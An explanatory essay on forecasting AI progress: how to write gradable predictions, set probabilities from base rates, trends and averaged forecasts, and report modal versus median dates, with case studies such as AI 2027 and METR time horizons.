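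That month Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams", though not uniformly. Greenblatt thinks the prediction was false in any straightforward sense, and he blames Amodei more for not admitting this than for being too optimistic.

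Anthropic's share kept rising. In January 2026, the head of its Claude Code product said he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). By May, fourteen months after Amodei spoke, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure is only a lower bound for the company as a whole. Google's figure in April was 75%.

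These numbers are why fair-minded people have reached different verdicts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as missed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) found a year later that Amodei wasn't exactly right but had mainly been too glib. He was early by months for Anthropic's own code and wrong by a wide margin for the world's code. The twelve-month statement is even harder to score because "may" doesn't commit him to any probability.

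Suppose Amodei had instead said: "By 10 September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase over the previous 30 days, according to a figure that Anthropic will publish." There would have been little dispute about whether the prediction came true. It would also have been less interesting, since a share of lines is a poor measure of how much useful work AI does. In autumn 2025, when AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, the company's employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40% faster. A forecaster who cares about speed should predict speed, even though it is harder to measure.

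### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, usually makes most of these choices. Since 2018 it has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition. According to the report's account of its method, each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. Nobody edits the wording after publication. A prediction counts as a full hit only if every condition comes true, and as a partial hit if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition.

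The scoring rule makes a large difference to the result. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten predictions from 2025. That is 20% if only full hits count, and 45% if partial hits earn half a point. One of the missed predictions was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents and that spending on advertising by such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, and one start-up's founder reported about $1 billion a year in transactions, so the forecasters could easily have claimed success if they had not set thresholds.

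Another of the ten predictions was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. Opponents won primaries, but the report came out in October, before the November general elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the verdict was partial because no one yet knew the effect on the results. A forecaster can avoid this by setting one date for the event and a later one for the grading.

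A clear threshold also lets readers check the grading. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the leading model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The best candidate reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The report graded this a hit, although by its own definition a prediction that approaches its threshold without crossing it is a partial hit at most. Benaich's team grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, but this case suggests that the full hits need checking too.

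The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition, threshold or source to settle it, so a year from now one reader could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong. It is also unclear whether the deadline is the end of 2027 or the next edition, which will presumably come out that autumn. Lee (2026) went through all nine predictions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* and found that this was the only one nobody could grade.

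By contrast, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, defines AGI by how well AI must perform, on what share of the tasks in each occupation, and at what cost. The cost limit rules out a system that can do the work but that hardly anyone could afford to use. No one could test all those tasks directly, so LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it has.

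The experts' conditional median year of 2050 is 23 years later than Benaich's date, but we can learn little from the gap about how far they disagree, because Benaich might expect much faster progress or might have a much easier test in mind.

People don't agree on what AGI is, and choosing a strict or a loose definition largely determines the predicted date. Lee uses this to defend leaving the definition out, but it is a better reason to publish two predictions than one that nobody can grade. Benaich could have given one probability for LEAP's definition and another for an easier one, such as an AI that can do most remote office jobs at any cost.

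### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose someone wants to warn that "AI will soon take over call-centre work". The claim can become a checkable prediction in six steps.

1. Event. "Take over" could mean that AI answers most calls or that call-centre workers lose their jobs. No public body counts the calls, so jobs are the more practical choice. The first draft is: "Fewer people in the United States will work as customer service representatives." This is a wider group than call-centre staff, and it leaves out American companies' call centres in Manila or Bangalore, where the first cuts might come.
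2. Threshold. A fall of 2% would make that draft true without supporting the warning. "At least 30% fewer" is large enough to matter and too large to be a quirk of the survey.
3. Date. "Soon" becomes a comparison between two years: the average for 2029 against the average for 2026.
4. Source. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly averages for individual occupations from its Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. The prediction should name that survey, because the Bureau's other counts use different methods and can give different totals.
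5. Unclear cases. The Bureau may revise its figures, so the first published averages count. A fall of 29.8% is a miss, with no rounding up. If the Bureau changes the occupation's definition and publishes no comparable figure, the prediction is void.
6. Conditions. A deep recession would cut these jobs whatever happened with AI. The prediction therefore holds only if US unemployment averages 7% or less in 2029.

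The result is longer and duller than the original:

> The number of people employed as customer service representatives in the United States will be at least 30% lower in 2029 than in 2026, according to the first yearly averages that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes from its Current Population Survey. This prediction is void if the Bureau publishes no comparable figures, or if the US unemployment rate averages more than 7% in 2029.

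The revised prediction no longer mentions AI. The survey can show that the jobs have gone but not why, and employers might have moved them abroad. A forecaster who wants to test whether AI is the cause could add a second prediction, for example that by the end of 2029 at least three of the five largest US banks will state in public filings that AI handles most of their customer calls without a human. Each prediction still needs a probability.

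## Setting the probability, and how accurate earlier AI predictions were

Forecasters mostly get their probabilities from base rates, from extending a trend, or from averaging several people's estimates. Using all three on the same question is worthwhile because a large gap between the answers often reveals a mistake in one of them.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. In his forecasting survey, Nicholas Carlini asked what share of people would call AI the most important problem. One respondent pointed out that the top answer in such polls has nearly always been below 20%, so it would take a huge crisis to push AI much higher. Carlini (2025) agreed, and was surprised that most other respondents expected AI to reach 20%. They could still be right, but anyone who predicts something so unusual needs a strong reason.

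The hard part is deciding which past events are similar. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of someone thinking of founding a start-up. That person could begin with the success rate of start-ups, of all new businesses, of their friends' companies, or of their own earlier projects. If those rates run from 10% to 50%, the choice between them matters more than any fine adjustment afterwards. Sempere would also break the path to success into steps and give each step a probability.

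Base rates are least reliable when something important has changed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved one. That is about 4% a year, which gives roughly a 12% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved another in September 2026. The 4% rate came from years when only people were working on the problems, so it didn't account for AI.

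### Extrapolating a trend

METR's time horizon for software tasks is a natural thing to extrapolate because it has grown fairly steadily. In April 2026 the best horizon at 80% success reached about three hours. If it doubles every d months, then t months later it will be

H = 3 × 2^(t/d) hours.

Over the eight months from April to December, 3 hours grows to 12 hours (3 × 2²) if the doubling time is four months, or to about 6.6 hours (3 × 2^(8/7)) if it is seven months.

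Both rates have support. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, reports a doubling about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps a faster one since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. But it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

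A forecaster who can't choose between these rates should give a range that covers at least 6.6 to 12 hours, rather than a narrow one around nine hours. A range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time should extend further in both directions, since growth could stall or exceed even the fast rate.

The formula can also turn uncertainty about the doubling time into a probability. To reach eight hours by December, the horizon has to double at least once every 5.7 months. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of that, the probability of reaching eight hours is also 60%, before allowing for the chance that METR publishes late or changes its test.

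The starting figure matters as much as the rate. From 20 April to 11 May, LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, ran a survey that asked for predictions of the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Starting at 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months gives almost exactly those predictions. On 8 May METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

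The panel also predicted when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even from the old starting point, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 at the slow rate, so the experts must have expected growth to slow sharply or had little faith in the trend.

A trend can also depend on how people measure it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and treats their average time on each as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This matters little for predicting METR's published figure, since the same error would affect April and December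 alike, but it matters for judging what AI can do, because a horizon of "three hours" might mean anything from 1.3 to 7 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length is also not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An extrapolation that starts at three hours should rely mainly on models that had already passed 30 minutes.

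Models can eventually become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, and it added much longer ones in November. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anyone predicting METR's figure should therefore specify which version of the test counts.

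The November tasks also show that a trend in coding may reveal little about other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

Some extrapolations fail within months. The Think Fast project used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict how well models would do without first writing out their reasoning. Its researchers expected the time horizon for this to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

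Percentage scores need a different curve. Todd says one of his mistakes in early 2025 was to think of progress as adding points to a score. When models can solve only a few of the problems in a test, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling near the top, since no model can score more than 100%.

### Averaging several forecasters

If several people estimate the same probability, their average will score at least as well as a typical member of the group. This follows from the Brier score. The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts:

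(p̄ − o)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − o)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here n is the number of forecasters, p̄ is their average forecast, and o is 1 or 0 as before. Suppose three people give an event 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. They score 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, an average of about 0.34. Their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

The median is often even more accurate than the mean, because one extreme answer can't move it far. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the two on questions that both superforecasters and the public had answered. For the superforecasters, the median and mean scored nearly the same, at 0.1110 and 0.1123 (lower is better). For the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586, probably because more of them gave extreme answers.

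Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. In LEAP's question about the end of 2026, the medians for experts, superforecasters and the public all lay between 3 and 3.5 hours, so combining the groups would have barely changed the estimate. Averaging helps most when people reach their estimates separately. Forecasters who want their colleagues' numbers should ask for them before mentioning their own.

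### The record on benchmarks

Predictions about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, give the clearest results because anyone can look up the scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four months the participants made predictions, argued about them in teams and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

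The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Models also beat most expectations on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four outcomes, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the AI experts 24.6%.

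The superforecasters did badly here, but their four errors weren't independent, because better language models explain all four outcomes. There were also few AI experts to compare them with; only nine gave a date for advanced AI, for example. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

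Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better on a survey about 2025. AI Digest recruited 421 people for it, mainly through its newsletter and X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

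| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
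| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey respondents were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But they had an easier task than the XPT forecasters because they were looking only one year ahead. It also helped somewhat that OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was still collecting answers.

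LEAP's experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous best models one each. With so few problems, luck can change the score a lot. FrontierMath provides stronger evidence. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

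An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence reports that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised both researchers and superforecasters. But forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got it "just right".

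### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

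jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about 2025. Most of the predictions in that collection had overestimated AI. One forecaster on X expected a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, and the best was about 37%. Another expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

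The two reviews differ mainly in whose predictions they count. Todd relied heavily on surveys, in which everyone answers the same questions, including people who expect little to happen. jessicata collected predictions people had volunteered, and warns that those who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Readers who see only the predictions that spread online will therefore overestimate how often forecasters overhype AI.

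The period Todd chose also matters. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts hedged in this way looked too slow. They might have looked too fast if progress had slowed again.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The biggest known miss came from AI researchers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. It was the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, though formal validation could take several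 years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

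Aidan McLau, who was on jessicata's list, had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That didn't happen, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, whereas a forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001 (lower is better). McLau was wrong about the year but had a much better idea of how fast AI was improving than someone who expected the first solution in the 2050s. Giving probabilities for several deadlines would have shown this difference.

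### Revenue

Forecasters made larger errors about revenue than about most benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' combined revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was nearly twice that. Epoch AI found two causes. First, the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $6.4 billion a year. Second, many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

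The two causes contributed about equally and together account for the whole error. The starting figure was too low by a factor of about 1.4, and so was the growth implied by the median forecast, which had revenue growing 3.4 times. The respondents could have avoided half the error by looking up a newer starting figure.

Two forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of December, but they passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted that its largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

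### Jobs and other effects on society

By contrast, according to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They somewhat underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Some thought that job losses or safety fears would push AI up the list of national problems, but the share of Americans who named computers or technology hardly changed. The respondents were also too optimistic about dangerous abilities. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did.

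A good record on jobs is less impressive than it sounds, because the forecasters mostly predicted little change. LEAP's forecast for entry-level hiring will be a harder test. Its median expert expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, about the same as now and less than half their 2019 share.

Models scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters expected, and AI companies earned far more, but neither has yet produced a large change in employment. Someone predicting AI's effect on an occupation therefore can't simply assume that the errors in benchmark forecasts apply to their prediction too.

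### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough numbers to compare its whole timetable with reality. For each number, the scenario's creators estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the prediction. For example, AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion by October, taking six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

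The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. That figure is an average across categories such as revenue and coding ability. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what the models can do. The range of 70 to 90% that Todd reported in October 2026 comes from a later update by the project.

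In one category, the result depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The project also judged most of its descriptions to be on pace, such as its description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. Such descriptions are easier to get right than numerical forecasts, and they were judged by the same people who wrote them.

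Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay its events without contradicting it. The events set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and research staff slows, as the scenario's creators expect. They should have expected some delay anyway, because their median dates were later than the scenario's.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can also be too sure of their predictions. Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. In February 2025, before any of the questions had been settled, Carlini could already see that the ranges for how well the best AI would do in a programming contest overlapped very little. At most half of them could contain the result, whatever it was. If the readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten ranges would contain it.

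Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was useless, so it probably wasn't bad luck on a single question. Some readers were 90% confident that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is very likely to contain the answer but is too wide to be much use to an investor.

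Carlini's readers aren't a representative sample, and many may have answered in a hurry. But anyone can repeat the check before publishing. If three colleagues give 90% ranges for the same quantity and no two of the ranges overlap, at least two will be wrong.

### Predictions for 2030 and later

Nearly all of these results come from predictions made three years ahead or less, and so far short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose predictions about 2050 to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the first 38 questions and views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Similarly, Epoch AI found in the 2025 survey that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether a model with those scores could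 run a company.

Short records also favour people who predict that nothing will change. In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

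Sempere explains why such a record can mislead. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will have a perfect score until a pandemic happens, and there is an 82% chance that none will happen in the first ten years. A forecaster who correctly says 2% will score slightly worse until the first pandemic. Even after one, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are almost the same. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the first forecaster averages 0.0200 and the second 0.0196, although only the second gave people a reason to prepare by stockpiling masks.

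Forecasters also get little practice at long-range questions, because they have to wait so long for the answers. Sempere worries that habits which help over a few months, such as expecting things to change slowly, may do harm over decades. In Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study, experts did well at predicting slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead, with a Brier score of 0.07, but AI has changed quickly.

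Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply, and superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by 2072. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its first LEAP report after readers noticed that one question had asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict, rather than to estimate how likely the event was.

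The results of even large surveys can change abruptly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe two surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys was a good reason to revise the forecasts, but such large changes in one year show that the earlier dates were not very firm. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whether its methods are calibrated.

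More XPT questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts 9%. If he has said so, that would count strongly in the experts' favour, since they thought it nine times as likely. Otherwise, the result would hardly distinguish the two groups, which gave that outcome 99% and 91%.

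## Stating the probability so that readers take it as meant

Many people took the title of AI 2027 to mean that the team behind it expected AGI in 2027. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo did think 2027 was the most likely single year. But his median date was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

### The dispute over the title

The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly finished. In the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that it would have been "annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least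 that fast. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events by even a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

Some of the objections came from people who also worry about AI. One complained that the title drew attention but would lose the team credibility once 2027 came. Another asked why the team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, and found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year. A third wanted the team to rename the scenario "If AI was 2027", since many people will remember only the title.

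Kokotajlo answered that the team had stated in the first footnote on the web page that their medians were longer, and that he had explained the difference in interviews. He hadn't expected people to make so much of it. He conceded that a different title might have been better. The team had chosen the name by surveying its members. His own first two choices, "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027", also contained the year, but in hindsight he preferred his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

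One defender of the title argued that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the date was a little early, and if it isn't, "AI 2029" would have looked almost as bad. This may be right about the team's reputation, but it doesn't help readers who use the date to make plans. Someone choosing between a job now and a three-year degree would want to know whether the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 20% or 80%.

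The team stated its uncertainty in a footnote, but many people see only the title. A forecaster who wants a year in the title should use the median year, or explain in the subtitle what the year represents.

### The most likely year and the median date

The earlier example about call centres included a prediction that at least three of the five largest US banks will state in public filings that AI handles most of their customer calls without a human. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for when that will first be true:

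| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42% | |

The modal year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is only a 20% chance that the event will happen then. The running total passes 50% during 2030, so that is the median. AI forecasts often have this shape because the event comes soon if the current pace continues, but could take an unknown number of decades if something gets in the way.

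Confusing the two dates can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. If a journalist quotes this forecaster's modal year in January and the median in June, readers will think the forecast has slipped by three years.

The phrase "by 2030" is also ambiguous. Some readers will take it to mean before 2030 begins, and others before it ends. In this example the first reading gives 48% and the second 58%, so the same forecast could mean either "probably not" or "probably". Writing "by the end of 2030" avoids the problem.

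### What the newspapers got wrong

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, whose date for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than its predecessor's (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). The Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror all reported this as a change in the expected date of humanity's destruction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the mistakes in those articles and in one by the Washington Post.

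Some of the articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Most also compared the old modal year with a date from a single run of the new model, with each of its many uncertain quantities set to its median value. That date isn't a mode, and it can differ a lot from the median of all the dates the model produces when the quantities vary.

Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run in which both stages take their median time lasts four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median for the whole project is ten years.

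The newspapers also attributed the date to the wrong person. The graph on the model's website used Lifland's settings by default, and several articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The team had explained at the top left of the page whose settings they were. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default, because he is the one journalists write about.

Inc.'s headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". AI 2027 has two endings, and AI kills almost everyone in only one of them, in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that even if AI with the wrong goals had taken control, he thought it less than 50% likely to kill all humans.

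In January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also carried, gave 2034 for superintelligence, a later milestone. These errors were still appearing in October, when Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that he had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034.

### How the medians really moved

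Forecasters can best prevent false comparisons by publishing a record of the same statistic for the same event. The AI Futures Project did this with both men's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
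| 2020 | About 2050, then 2030 in November | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median moved later by two or three years and Lifland's by about four. Newspapers were right that both men had pushed back their forecasts. These changes are substantial but much smaller than the earlier shifts in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by about 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, and Lifland's by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025.

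The early entries are rough. Nobody asked Kokotajlo for a median in 2018, so the 2070 entry is a guess based on the 30% chance he had put on human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which might come before or after AGI. A forecaster who writes down the median and the definition of the event each time will have a much better record to show a journalist.

The record also separates the forecasters' own estimates from their models' outputs. In April 2025, two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. When a model's output changes, the forecasters' opinions may therefore not change by the same amount.

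Both men changed their forecasts again soon after the January articles, this time to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, six months before Voss's article appeared, their medians for AGI had moved about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

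Each step added to a scenario makes the whole story less probable (ten steps at 80% each leave only about an 11% chance), but readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim. Someone who finds each step plausible may conclude that the whole story will probably happen.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters make the same mistake. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. The second estimate should have been lower, since relations might break down for many reasons other than Poland, but it averaged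 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving people a reason to expect it.

Each group saw only one of the two questions. People reading a scenario are usually in the same position as the group that saw the version with the invasion of Poland, because they never see the plain version.

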